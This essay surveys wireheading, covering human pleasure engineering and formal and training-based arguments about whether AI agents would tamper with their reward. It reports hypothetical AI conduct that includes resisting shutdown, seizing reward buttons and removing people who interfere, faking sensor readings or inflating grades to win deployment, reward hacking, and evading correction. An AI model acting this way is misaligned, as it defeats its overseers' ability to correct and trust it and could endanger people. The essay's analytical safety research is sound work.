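Gómez-Emilsson would let people alter their reward systems directly, provided that they could still earn a living. The first obstacle he describes, in *Wireheading Done Right*, is that the brain counteracts pleasure through two feedback mechanisms, tolerance and rebound. Tolerance makes each use of a drug less effective than the last. Rebound brings on the opposite feeling when someone stops, so that too much of a calming drug leaves a long spell of mild anxiety and too much of an exciting one leaves mild depression. Electrodes in the pleasure centres apparently avoid both, which also removes two reasons to stop. He also divides pleasure into three kinds, each of which causes different problems when pursued alone.

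| Kind of euphoria | What brings it on | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Stimulants, exercise, looking forward to something | Attention shrinks to the present and to one or two activities |
| Slow | Opioids, massage, hugging a loved one | Less work gets done |
| Spiritual | Philosophy, meditation, prayer, psychedelics | Strange beliefs, and sometimes severe distress |

Fast euphoria is the hardest to control because it reinforces whatever a person is doing at the time. Someone on methamphetamine may spend tens of hours on one video game and become attached to the game as well as the drug. Slow euphoria disturbs motivation less, so he thinks a guaranteed minimum of it would be a more feasible way to raise the baseline.

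His main safeguard is to make the three kinds of euphoria take turns. Engineers would keep a form of tolerance, so that each euphoria temporarily dulled the response to itself, but would replace the rebound with easier access to the next kind. He illustrates this with an imaginary couple, Link and Leona, who wake up full of energy and work at full capacity. In the afternoon they become wildly creative and explore psychedelic-like states, and at night they relax as deeply as if they had taken heroin. Resting makes their energy available again the next morning. They always feel good but never want to stay in one state for long.

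He based the idea partly on his own analysis of mood reports from hundreds of thousands of users of a social network, who picked from a list of 176 emotion words. Some emotions, such as "hopeful" and "relieved", often came between depressed moods and positive ones. Users who reported feeling "blessed" or "loved" tended to stay in positive moods for longer than expected. Moods evidently follow regular sequences, but the reports cannot show whether changing one mood would change the next, and nobody has built even one link of the proposed cycle.

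Gómez-Emilsson also proposes that such minds could compete with the pure replicators he fears if they sold their discoveries. Teams of blissful explorers, which he calls "Super-Shulgin Academies", would map states of consciousness and teach customers how to reach the best ones. He notes that making people happier is already a trillion-dollar industry.

He judges the plan by three tests from evolutionary game theory. To last, a strategy must do well against other strong strategies, do well against itself, and resist rivals designed to exploit it. Explorers who share discoveries would do well among themselves. He hopes that knowing more than anyone else about consciousness, and admitting only benevolent researchers, would protect them from exploitation. But they can compete with other strong strategies only while they have buyers. He admits that a society of pure replicators would have no use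 for the academies, and that the replicators would win if demand fell low enough. His plan is therefore for happy minds to use the present market to gain power before that market disappears.

### Pleasure as a wage

A simpler way to contain pleasure is to provide it only for finished work. Evolution already uses pleasure in roughly this way, as Turchin and a co-author point out, and experimenters have steered animals with rewarding brain stimulation. An engineered bridge inspector might get an hour of bliss for each completed inspection and feel ordinary the rest of the time. Her employer could decide how much working time to give up to pleasure, but would need to time the bliss carefully. If fast euphoria reinforces whatever accompanies it, an inspector who felt it while resting would develop a stronger habit of resting.

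Whether the design works depends on who controls the lever. If the inspector controls it, only her own resolve keeps her from choosing constant bliss over work. If her employer controls it, Tomasik's argument about faked rewards implies that she has a strong motive to seize it. Suppose she gets one blissful hour a day, would get twenty-four if she seized the lever, and would lose all future bliss if she tried and failed. If she cares only about the number of blissful hours, she should try whenever her chance of success is better than 1 in 24, or about 4 per cent.

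A high baseline would make her more cautious. If she lives at +80, could reach +100 with the lever and would fall to zero if caught, she should try only if her chance of success is above 80 per cent. But abolishing misery would weaken the deterrent. If designers have made +70 the lowest feeling possible, getting caught lowers her by only ten points, and she should try if her chance is above one in three. These sums assume that she wants things in proportion to how much she would like them. If she craved the lever more than that, she could try at much worse odds.

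A bridge inspector who is paid in pleasure can report inspections she never made, even if she can't reach the lever that delivers the pleasure. Her employer must therefore protect the lever, check her work and resist using the lever for his own pleasure. An inspector who cared about the bridges themselves would need much less watching, but then there would be little reason to pay her in pleasure.

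### What competitors would strip out

A rival could also leave out the pleasure altogether, as Pearce's own argument about pain suggests. If humans can hand the function of pain to unfeeling devices, a competitor could do the same with pleasure and keep whatever time or energy the pleasure had used.

Pearce replies that conscious minds can do things digital computers never will, so AI "will augment us, not supplant us". Even if some tasks require consciousness, competitors could use unfeeling machines for all the others. A worker can also be conscious without being happy. Gómez-Emilsson worries less about exotic machines than about people who turn themselves into efficient, joyless workers, because they look like everyone else and may be harder to stop. His example is a colleague who takes modafinil, a wakefulness-promoting drug, to maximise his income.

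Gómez-Emilsson suggests that happiness has been rare because intense experiences use calories, which were scarce on the savannah and are plentiful now. Having plenty of calories allows for more pleasure, but a rival who goes without it can still use the saved calories for growth. His list of traits for a successful wirehead has the same weakness. He includes constant good feeling for ethical reasons, and he includes an accurate picture of the world and the ability to produce useful information to keep the wirehead employable. A rival could copy the employable traits and skip the good feeling. Selling pleasant states may be an exception, because a seller who could not feel them would have trouble testing them.

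## The case that a far-sighted wirehead would still compete

Pearce and Gómez-Emilsson would keep a happy mind working by controlling how it gets its pleasure. Some computer scientists doubt that a wirehead would be idle even without such controls, and they see its activity as a danger. A mind that presses its own reward button still needs electricity, working hardware and freedom from interference. If it cares about next year's reward as well as today's, it has a reason to secure all three, which could bring it into competition with everyone else.

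### Four agents and a delusion box

The standard formal model comes from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). At each step, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation. The history is the list of all actions and observations so far. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it assigns a probability to every computer program that could have produced the history.

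A utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and a horizon function sets how much the score at each future step counts. An action's value is the probability-weighted average of the total future score it could lead to, assuming the agent keeps choosing well. The agent picks the action with the highest value. The agent is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a rational learner, which no real computer could run exactly. The model therefore describes what an agent with given goals would do if it always planned well.

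Ring and Orseau then put a delusion box between the environment and the agent. With each action, the agent writes a small program for the box that can change the next observation before the agent receives it. The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward. They give the box to four agents that differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

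The reward-seeking agent's score is the reward number in each observation, so it programs the box to report 1, the maximum, for ever. It may hesitate while it is unsure that the box exists. Suppose it assigns probability *p* to the box existing and could get an average reward *r* by working without it. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Working without it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even assuming that a world without a box would give the maximum reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). A higher *r* can delay wireheading in this model but can't prevent it. The threshold is 67 per cent if *r* is 0.5 and 91 per cent if *r* is 0.9.

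The goal-seeking agent's goal is a pattern of observations, so it is not world-directed. The agent scores 1 once, when its observations match that pattern, and the value of the score halves with each step of delay. It uses the box whenever faking the observations is sufficiently faster than producing them without the box. If faking them takes three steps and producing them without the box takes ten, a 1 per cent chance that the box exists is enough for the agent to try it.

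The prediction-seeking agent scores each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show it something monotonous.

The knowledge-seeking agent scores by ruling out environments it might be in. It does not consistently use the delusion box, because the box can show it only what it wrote itself, and it learns nothing about the outside world from that. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best model for a general artificial intelligence.

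Of the three agents that use the box, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their real observations, so they can no longer see their surroundings. The reward-seeking agent overwrites only one number, its reward, and still sees everything else. Pearce's claim that direct stimulation destroys sensitivity to the surroundings may hold for brains with electrodes in them, but a software wirehead could be permanently blissful and still notice an intruder.

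### When the environment can rewrite the agent

An agent that cannot die has nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau's second model places the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and change it. They also define a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

They then take a simple case in which the environment can replace the reward-seeking agent only with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to report 0. The reward-seeking agent sets its reward to 1 as long as its code is intact, and the reward is 0 if the environment replaces it. The survival agent scores outcomes by the same rule. Because the two agents also have the same horizon, their best plans are the same, and an observer who saw only how they acted on the world could not tell them apart.

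The proof covers only this special case, and only for an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to converge on the same behaviour, but they present this as a reasonable assumption. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems.

They describe two likely outcomes for the goal-seeking agent. It might pursue its goal honestly, or it might first seek a safe state in which to use the box undisturbed, whether by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it must observe the world to stay safe, and every observation risks a wrong prediction.

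A survival agent is not necessarily a good competitor, though. Ring and Orseau show that it will stop exploring in some environments. If it comes to believe that an action would get its code deleted, even for a single step, it may never try that action again, and so never learn whether the danger has passed. A rival that took the risk could discover a better source of energy while the survival agent was still avoiding that action. A survival agent also doesn't value growth in itself, so it will grow only if growth makes it safer.

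### From staying on to gathering power

Other work generalizes the link between continued reward and resistance to shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can leave an off-button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, he proves that under certain conditions an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers some prospect it foresees with the button unpressed to some prospect it foresees with the button pressed. A wirehead that receives reward only while it is running has that preference. *The Law of Stop* (2026) adds that patience can strengthen the incentive to interfere with the button, and that Thornley's agents often interfere even when they must give something up to do so.

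A wirehead would also need resources to defend the button that keeps its reward on, even if the button is small. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a superintelligence that cared only about one small region of space would still have reason to gather resources from far outside it, both to build stronger defences and to calculate better ways of using the region. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources so that it could keep rechecking its count.

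Bostrom adds two qualifications that matter for competition. First, the agent keeps checking only while it has nothing better to do, and for a wirehead that must stop pressing for reward to work, pressing is often better. Second, his argument works best for an agent without serious rivals. If others of similar power exist, they may already hold the resources, and gathering more may not be worthwhile.

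*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a related mathematical argument by Turner and colleagues, which implies that agents with most possible goals would tend to avoid shutdown. One objection is that facts about most possible goals are weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. This objection has less force against a wirehead, because its goal is already specified. Another is that avoiding shutdown is much less extreme than pursuing a goal to the point of catastrophe. This one applies to wireheads too, since an agent could want to stay on without wanting to own everything.

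### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's six assumptions

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) tries to show how an agent's desire for reward leads to catastrophe. In its main example, a magic box displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the theory that its reward depends on the number on the box and the theory that its reward depends on whatever the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes to 1, the agent's best plan is to keep the paper there and stop anyone from ever removing it.

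The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He also describes how most of them could fail.

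| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms theories about its environment at least as well as a human does | It gets high rewards without thinking about where reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Its designers make it pessimistic, or keep it close to imitating humans |
| It has no strong bias against the theory that reward is a physical signal | It has only ever seen a toy world, such as a chessboard |
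| It can test the two theories cheaply | It is short-sighted, so the test uses up too much of the time it cares about, or it no longer sees its rewards |
| It can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out | Its operators seal it in a room with a human for each round of training |
| It can probably beat weaker agents in a contest, if winning is possible | No AI ever becomes that capable |

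Cohen estimates a 10 per cent chance that all such agents would break at least one assumption if people built them without trying to avoid the problem, and he calls even that deliberately optimistic. He expects developers to want agents that plan over the long term and keep learning, which would rule out both ways the fourth assumption could fail. Everitt and colleagues have proposed agent designs that remove the reason to tamper, but Cohen replies that their remedy for faked inputs needs a perfect model of the world, which nobody can supply.

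A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the essay accepts that advanced agents may interfere with their reward but does not see how catastrophe follows from the six assumptions alone. The criticism is fair, because how many resources an agent takes also depends on how far ahead it plans and how much safety it thinks is enough.

The first assumption is the most disputed. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, and that these are usually about the task. An AI rewarded for putting away rubbish would come to care about rubbish, and would have no reason to seize the button. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that repeatedly gets a new video game and fifty attempts at it. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and deliberately pursue it. He thinks an agent that learned this strategy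 would try it elsewhere. *When is reward ever the optimization target* contains another objection to Turner, based on meta-learning, in which training produces an agent with its own learning process.

However, even Turner, a leading critic, accepts that a perfect reward maximiser such as AIXI would be dangerous rather than idle, because it would kill everyone and then wirehead for ever. He doubts, though, that training produces anything like AIXI.

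### What patience is worth

A simple calculation shows when a wirehead would put off pressing its button to make the button safer. Pressing gives a reward of 1 per step, and at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that someone switches the wirehead off for good. Fifty steps of work without reward would cut that risk to 0.1 per cent. Africa and Ting's proof does not apply here because this wirehead can lose its button.

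The discount factor, γ, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later, compared with the same reward now. A reward loses half its weight after about 690 steps when γ is 0.999, but after fewer than seven when γ is 0.9.

If the risk of being switched off at each step is *q*, pressing for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − *q*)). Working first multiplies the value of the safer future by (0.99γ)^50, which accounts for the delay and the roughly 40 per cent chance of being switched off before the work is done.

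| Plan | Value at γ = 0.999 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Press now and never work | 91 | 9.174 |
| Work for 50 steps, then press | 288 | 0.03 |
| Press and work at the same time for 50 steps, then only press | 327 | 9.177 |

The patient wirehead does more than three times as well by working first, even though it may never get to press the button. The impatient one would lose almost everything by working first. The two differ only in how much they value future reward. Working first and pressing the button immediately are equally good at a discount factor of about 0.994, at which a reward loses half its weight after about 112 steps.

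A wirehead that lacks foresight would also press at once, however patient it was, because it would not know that work could make it safer. Tomasik's light-seeking robot, for example, has no model of the world with which to predict that its battery will run down. Idleness therefore comes from impatience or lack of foresight, not from wireheading alone.

The last row of the table describes a wirehead like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, which can set its reward to 1 and still act on the world. It doesn't have to choose between pressing and working. Even the impatient wirehead gains from working, but so little that a trivial effort would deter it.

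### How much a wirehead would work

A patient wirehead may not work for long. Suppose that every fifty more steps of work would cut the risk by a factor of ten. With a discount factor of 0.999, the wirehead would work for 150 steps, bringing the risk down to 0.001 per cent, and then press for the rest of its life. Working another fifty steps would reduce the value of its future from about 990 to about 950, because the remaining risk is too small to justify the delay. A wirehead that did not discount the future at all would never press, because it would always gain by working another fifty steps first.

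A wirehead can safely retire only if the danger stays away. If rivals keep finding new ways to attack, it has to keep working. Suppose it can divide each step between work and pressing, and that regular work holds the risk at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The patient wirehead would spend up to 82 per cent of its time working for this protection, and the impatient one up to about 7 per cent. If an hour a day were enough, the patient wirehead would work only that hour.

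It would not need to work even that much if someone else reliably protected its reward. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers do this. Its example is an AI that would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of leaving it with 0. Developers would give it the full reward after every task unless they caught it undermining them, plus a small bonus for good work. The AI would then have little reason to rebel unless it was more confident of succeeding than of the developers keeping their promise. But according to the essay, such an AI might become lazier and, for example, stop trying after its code had failed several tests, and the arrangement probably wouldn't hold once AIs are vastly more powerful than people.

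A wirehead that does not control its own button has more reason to work. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes imagines giving an AI a few presses of a button to get it hooked, as an animal might be on a drug, and then offering more presses in return for work. The AI might turn $100,000 into $1 billion for a press that would come only after a year of checks for lawbreaking. Only a patient AI would bother, and it might work very hard, but Byrnes expects it to seize the button as soon as it can, and probably to remove anyone who might interfere. It might also build a robot to press the button, or build more buttons.

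A commenter replies that human addicts often want to stop wanting their drug, so a clever AI might remove its craving instead. Byrnes answers that addicts have other desires that conflict with the drug, and that designers could remove those other desires from an AI before introducing the button. That would make the craving more stable, but also make the AI more single-minded about protecting the button.

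### How far ahead trained systems look

Whether AI systems would be patient enough to compete in this way depends partly on how people train them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses AIs that want a high reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. If developers score an AI after each small task, it has little time to take over anything before the reward arrives. If it regards its whole working life as one episode, taking over becomes a much more plausible way to get a high score. Some AIs might care only about the reward that follows from a single action, which would make them even less dangerous than AIs scored after each small task. They would do their tasks because the tasks earn the reward, but they would not build defences for a future they did not care about.

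Designers who fear a takeover might therefore prefer impatient AIs. Byrnes quotes a scheme from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which an AI gets 99 per cent of its maximum possible utility from its first reward token, 99 per cent of the remainder from its second, and so on. If rebelling always carried at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token, and cooperating less than a 1 per cent risk, the AI would always cooperate. Bostrom notes that the AI might not trust its operators to deliver the tokens. If it does trust them, its impatience makes it a useful worker but a weak competitor. Owners who decide which systems to copy could therefore favour impatient ones, even though those systems would do worse if they had to compete for survival without owners.

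### What happens to the selection argument

Direct reward would replace useful work for wireheads that are impatient, cannot foresee danger, or feel safe enough to retire. A far-sighted wirehead whose reward is under threat would keep working. Selection among wireheads would then favour patience, and their descendants might be much harder to displace than the first generation. The surviving AIs could therefore include some wireheads, contrary to Schmidhuber's prediction.

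Far-sighted wireheads could still lose ground to rivals that want growth for its own sake. If a rival grows at 10 per cent a year, and a wirehead spends 18 per cent of its time pressing and grows proportionally slower, the wirehead's resources as a share of the rival's halve about every 39 years. The wirehead can avoid this only if pressing takes almost no time or energy, or if it sees the rival's growth as a threat and gives up more of its pleasure to keep pace.

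A wirehead could also leave the work to others. Cohen describes an AI that builds a helper to gather power and protect its reward channel, and the helper keeps working even if someone switches off the original. The helpers need no reward buttons of their own, and they could multiply as fast as any productive competitor. If this worked, the wirehead would be very fit as measured by the resources it controls, though there might only ever be one blissful mind.

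## The case that goals about the world prevent wireheading

A far-sighted wirehead would compete hard, but only to protect its reward button. Other writers doubt that a capable mind with a goal about the world would press the button, since pressing it would not advance that goal. If most capable minds are like this, productive competitors will have few wireheads to replace.

### One choice, two objectives

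Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, set out the two kinds of objective side by side. An agent that maximises reward gives an action *a* the value

V(*a*) = Σ P(*r* | *a*) × *r*

where *r* is a reward signal and P(*r* | *a*) is the probability of receiving it after that action. An agent with a world-directed goal uses

V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*s*)

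where *s* is a state of the world as the agent models it, and *u*(*s*) is how good that state is by the agent's present goal. Over many steps, each agent adds up these values. The reward signal does not appear in the second formula, so faking it gains the agent nothing.

Suppose a caretaker robot has 100 rainy days to look after a house with a leaking roof. A sensor in the attic sends it a reward of 1 each day the attic seems dry. Repairing the roof takes ten days and has a 90 per cent chance of working. Sealing the sensor in a jar takes one day and always works.

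| Plan | Expected total reward | Expected dry days |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the roof | 81 | 81 |
| Seal the sensor | 99 | 0 |
| Seal the sensor, then repair the roof | 99 | 80 |

A robot that maximises reward seals the sensor and then has no reason to repair the roof. One that wants a dry house repairs the roof and leaves the sensor alone, because sealing it would waste a day. If neither could reach the sensor, both would repair the roof, and their owner could not tell them apart.

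The robot whose goal is a dry house would also refuse to change that goal so that any house counted as dry, because a wet house has no value under its present goal.

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether you would enter a machine that gave you the most pleasant delusions possible but made you useless to the real world. In Everitt and Hutter's comparison, an agent that maximises reward would enter the machine, while an agent with a goal about the world would refuse.

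### Why a mind would protect its goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early general case for this view in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect both whatever measures their success and their utility functions, the formulas that score outcomes by how much the system wants them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines a malicious arsonist giving a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent would then spend its whole future destroying what it now values, so it has a strong reason to guard its goal beforehand.

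Omohundro describes a chess-playing robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to maximize the counter, it can raise the counter without playing, but doing so achieves nothing if its goal is to win games. He therefore thinks that an AI's vulnerability to wireheading depends on how its designers formulate its goal.

Bostrom argues that keeping its goal can matter more to software than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, as long as the other copies have the same goal. He adds that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what they are. The argument may therefore fit software with an explicit goal better than it fits people.

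Both writers allow exceptions. An agent might delete part of a goal that takes up too much memory and will probably never matter. It might also adopt a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and show this desire to its rivals to deter attacks. Bostrom's example is an agent that makes itself value keeping promises so that others will trade with it. Such changes would usually make an agent a stronger competitor.

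Hibbard (2011) proves in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent will not rewrite its goal if it discounts the future at a constant rate, nothing in its environment can read or alter its program, and it changes itself only for a definite improvement. The agent scores every possible successor by its present goal, and no successor can score higher than one that keeps that goal and pursues it as well as possible. The second condition fails when rivals can read each other's goals, so goals such as taking revenge or keeping promises can then be worth adopting. The proof also covers agents that want only reward, so an agent that already wants to wirehead would protect that goal too.

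### Why it would keep watching the world

A mind perceives the world only through its senses, so a goal about the world has to work through beliefs. Hibbard illustrates this with his dogs. He cannot see them, but he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He has a reason to avoid anything that would give him false beliefs about them. A film on television shows him things that are not happening, but he knows it is make-believe, so it does not change his beliefs about the dogs.

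In one of his formal examples, the agent can see a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then resets at random. The agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875 points a step. It could instead use a simple delusion box to make itself see whatever it had predicted. But its score depends on the real switch, as far as its model can track it. With false observations it could only guess, and its average would fall to 0.5, so it doesn't use the box.

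Hibbard gives two examples in which a goal about the world prevents wireheading, but he does not prove that it does so for agents in general. He notes that an agent that had fully learned a perfectly predictable world would no longer need to observe it, and so would lose that reason to avoid false observations. Designers also have to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model of the world. If they tell it to keep John Smith healthy, it must find matches for "John Smith" and "healthy" in its own model, and it may find neither.

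### Two kinds of tampering and their remedies

The robot might seal the sensor, which would give its reward program false inputs, or it might edit the program itself. Everitt and colleagues show that these two kinds of tampering need different remedies.

The method is to draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. If designers remove every such path, even a far more intelligent agent has no reason to tamper. If a path remains, the agent may or may not have a reason.

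As a remedy for agents editing their reward programs, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that an agent score all its predicted futures with the reward program it has now. In one version of the grid of rocks and diamonds, the program mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds at first. A user standing in the grid corrects the program if the agent passes by, but the agent can also edit it.

An ordinary reward maximiser changes its reward program so that rocks and diamonds both earn points, and then collects both. An agent that scores the future by its present program, and foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, does not wirehead, but it avoids the user and goes on collecting the rocks that the program rewards by mistake. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if it would always follow its present program. It has no reason to avoid the user or change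 the program, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. Its owner can easily correct it, but a rival who got hold of the controls could redirect it just as easily.

The remedy for false inputs, which builds on Hibbard's work, is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds onto its own camera lens. A program that counts the diamonds in view would reward the agent for the pictures, but one that uses the agent's own estimate of where the diamonds are would not, because the agent could still keep track of the real ones. This works only if the program reads the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent sometimes gets accurate evidence about its task. Designers can combine the two remedies, but they still have to choose a good goal.

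### What training produces

The argument so far assumes that designers can choose what an agent wants. In practice, they often reward a system for good behaviour and hope that it learns the right goal. In an essay that Cohen disputes, Turner argues that this process would usually produce something other than a desire for reward.

In his example, someone goes out for pizza with friends. The taste strengthens thoughts about the world, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see friends. If the person had instead been thinking about activating their reward circuitry, the taste would have strengthened that thought and moved them a little closer to wireheading.

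Turner argues that selecting systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that want it, since evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, yet people mostly want other things. Training also selects for wanting anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as for wanting reward itself. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches the place with the only red object, an agent that wants red objects does as well in training as one that wants reward. Similarly, if the caretaker robot can never reach its sensor, a robot that wants dry houses does as well in training as one that wants dry readings.

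Turner then argues that an agent that already cares about dry houses will protect that goal by refusing to press a reward button, because it will foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about the button. The agent must learn to care about houses first. If it happened to press the button early in training, the reward would make it more likely to press again. Turner advises keeping the button away until the agent can understand what pressing it would do, much as parents keep cocaine away from babies.

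Critics reply that Turner's argument covers too few systems. He wrote mainly about methods that strengthen or weaken behaviour directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. For example, a system that chooses each move by searching for the highest predicted reward is aiming at reward, whatever habits it has also picked up.

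Language models raise a further difficulty, which Turner has since acknowledged. In 2022, he assumed that a system would learn to care about other things long before it knew what reward was, as children do. But a language model has read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before its reward training begins. So it may think from the start about how a grader will score its answer, and training can strengthen that thought. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reward training won't produce a system that tampers with its reward and chooses a higher signal over a finished task more than 70 per cent of the time. He points out that a Claude model given the chance to rewrite its own reward function almost never did so.

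He also argues that much of the cheating people have observed is a different problem from wireheading. A model that copies the expected answers into its code to pass its tests is reward hacking, but it has not tampered with the reward channel. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may not want reward for its own sake. It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AI, or seeking reward for some other purpose.

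Goals about the world rule out tampering for its own sake, but they can encourage it as a means to something else. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its own grades even when they no longer affect its reward, because good grades could persuade people to deploy it. Similarly, a caretaker robot that wanted as many dry houses as possible might fake the readings from the first house so that its owner would put it in charge of ten more. Such a robot would still work hard, though its owner might not get what he paid for.

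### How the argument could fail

Even a mind that wants the truth can come to hold false beliefs about the world. Tomasik notes that people often end up with comforting beliefs even though they can't choose them at will. Believing in heaven is rewarding whether or not heaven exists, and someone troubled by news may turn to a favourite commentator who is sure to explain it away. Software that could edit its own beliefs could adopt comforting ones much more easily. Tomasik suggests separating the part of an AI that chooses actions from the part that forms beliefs, but admits that an AI would have to change both to become smarter. He thinks it would make such changes very carefully, though he is unsure and has heard of real AIs that wireheaded.

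A goal can also be about the wrong part of the world. Sensors are physical objects, so "make the sensor read dry" is formally a goal about the world. Everitt and Hutter construct a goal of this kind and show that tampering fully satisfies it. Designers therefore have to make the goal depend on whether the house is dry, not on the sensor's reading, which is difficult if they can't interpret the agent's model.

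An agent that learns its goal from a reward signal has another way to wirehead. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess agent that is two-thirds sure its task is to win and one-third sure its task is to lose. It can reach a neutral position, which is worth 0 on either theory, or it can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to 1. Losing with a reward of 1 fits only the theory that its task was to lose, so the agent expects to judge itself a complete success. People sometimes do something similar when they fail at a career and decide they never wanted it.

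The proposed remedy forbids any action that the agent expects to shift its beliefs about its goal in a particular direction. Deciding to open the fridge should not change how likely you think it is to contain milk, though seeing the milk should. Under this rule, losing on purpose is worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. The proof covers only an agent that takes a single action, and extending it to a long series of actions is still an open problem.

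*Two notions of a goal* points out that humans are born with very few of the states they later aim for and learn most of them from feedback. This learning continues throughout life, so people revise their goals while pursuing them, whereas a system whose training has stopped only pursues the goals it already has. Someone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine today might therefore accept it after years of smaller comforts have changed their goals.

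Tomasik's parent might also accept a small dose today without any change in her values. She gives her own happiness full weight and the happiness of each of her two children half weight. Suppose an hour a day in the machine raises her happiness by 3 points and lowers each child's by 1. By her own goal, she gains 3 − 1 = 2 points, so she should do it. If living in the machine permanently would raise her happiness by 10 points and lower each child's by 12, she would lose 2 points overall and should refuse. But if a better machine raised her happiness by 20 points with the same loss to each child, she should live in it permanently.

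Most people's goals are probably mixed like the parent's. Turner thinks that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. Everitt and colleagues list virtual reality among real cases of tampering, since people build it partly to fool their own reward systems. Caring about the world therefore gives people only limited protection from wireheading, depending on how good the machine is and how much it harms the things they care about. If using the machine for an hour a day would gradually make the parent care less about her children, she has another reason to refuse, provided she foresees the change.

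### What would be left for selection to do

If capable minds refuse to wirehead, there is little variation for selection to act on. A few might still wirehead through false beliefs or badly specified goals. Suppose that each year 0.1 per cent of productive minds' resources pass to these accidental wireheads, whose resources stop growing while everyone else's grow at 10 per cent. The wireheads' share would settle at about 1 per cent, by the same reasoning as for minds that take up the habit.

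Even that may be too high for minds that can improve themselves. Omohundro observes that markets and evolution select only against weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting. A self-improving AI could look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, and remove a tendency to wirehead before it did any harm.

Minds with goals about the world could be strong competitors. Omohundro expects even a chess robot to resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources, because doing so would let it play more chess. Tomasik expects most AIs with sophisticated beliefs about the world to spread into space. But the chess robot would still spend some of its resources on chess, and a rival that spent everything on growth would grow faster. So selection could still favour some goals over others, even if no mind faked its reward.

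A goal about the world also doesn't determine how the agent pursuing it feels. The formula for such an agent includes its own pleasure only if pleasure is part of what it wants, so a mind that works tirelessly on bridges could be delighted, miserable or unconscious. The goal could also be the happiness of others. An AI with that goal might refuse to press the reward button for itself but press it for everyone else, while doing the work of keeping them alive.

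## What brain stimulation does to animals and people

Animals and patients with electrodes in the brain's reward system are the nearest thing to real wireheads, so they offer a test of whether a mind able to trigger its own reward neglects work and survival. Rats with food and stimulation available all day pressed a lever for stimulation for weeks and kept eating. Some rats starved, as in the popular story of a wired rat that presses its lever until it dies, but only when they had a short time each day to eat.

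### Olds's rats

James Olds, a psychologist then at McGill University, recalls on HedWeb's *James Olds* page that he was planning to explore a part of the brain that controls sleep. Researchers at Yale had found a place in the brain where animals avoided stimulation, and he wanted to know whether there was anywhere they would seek it. The National Academy of Sciences memoir *James Olds* (1999) describes how he gave a rat quarter-second bursts of current as it wandered around an open space, and noticed that it kept going back to where it had received the last one. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) then reported that rats would learn to stimulate their own septal area, a region of the forebrain, and several other places in the brain.

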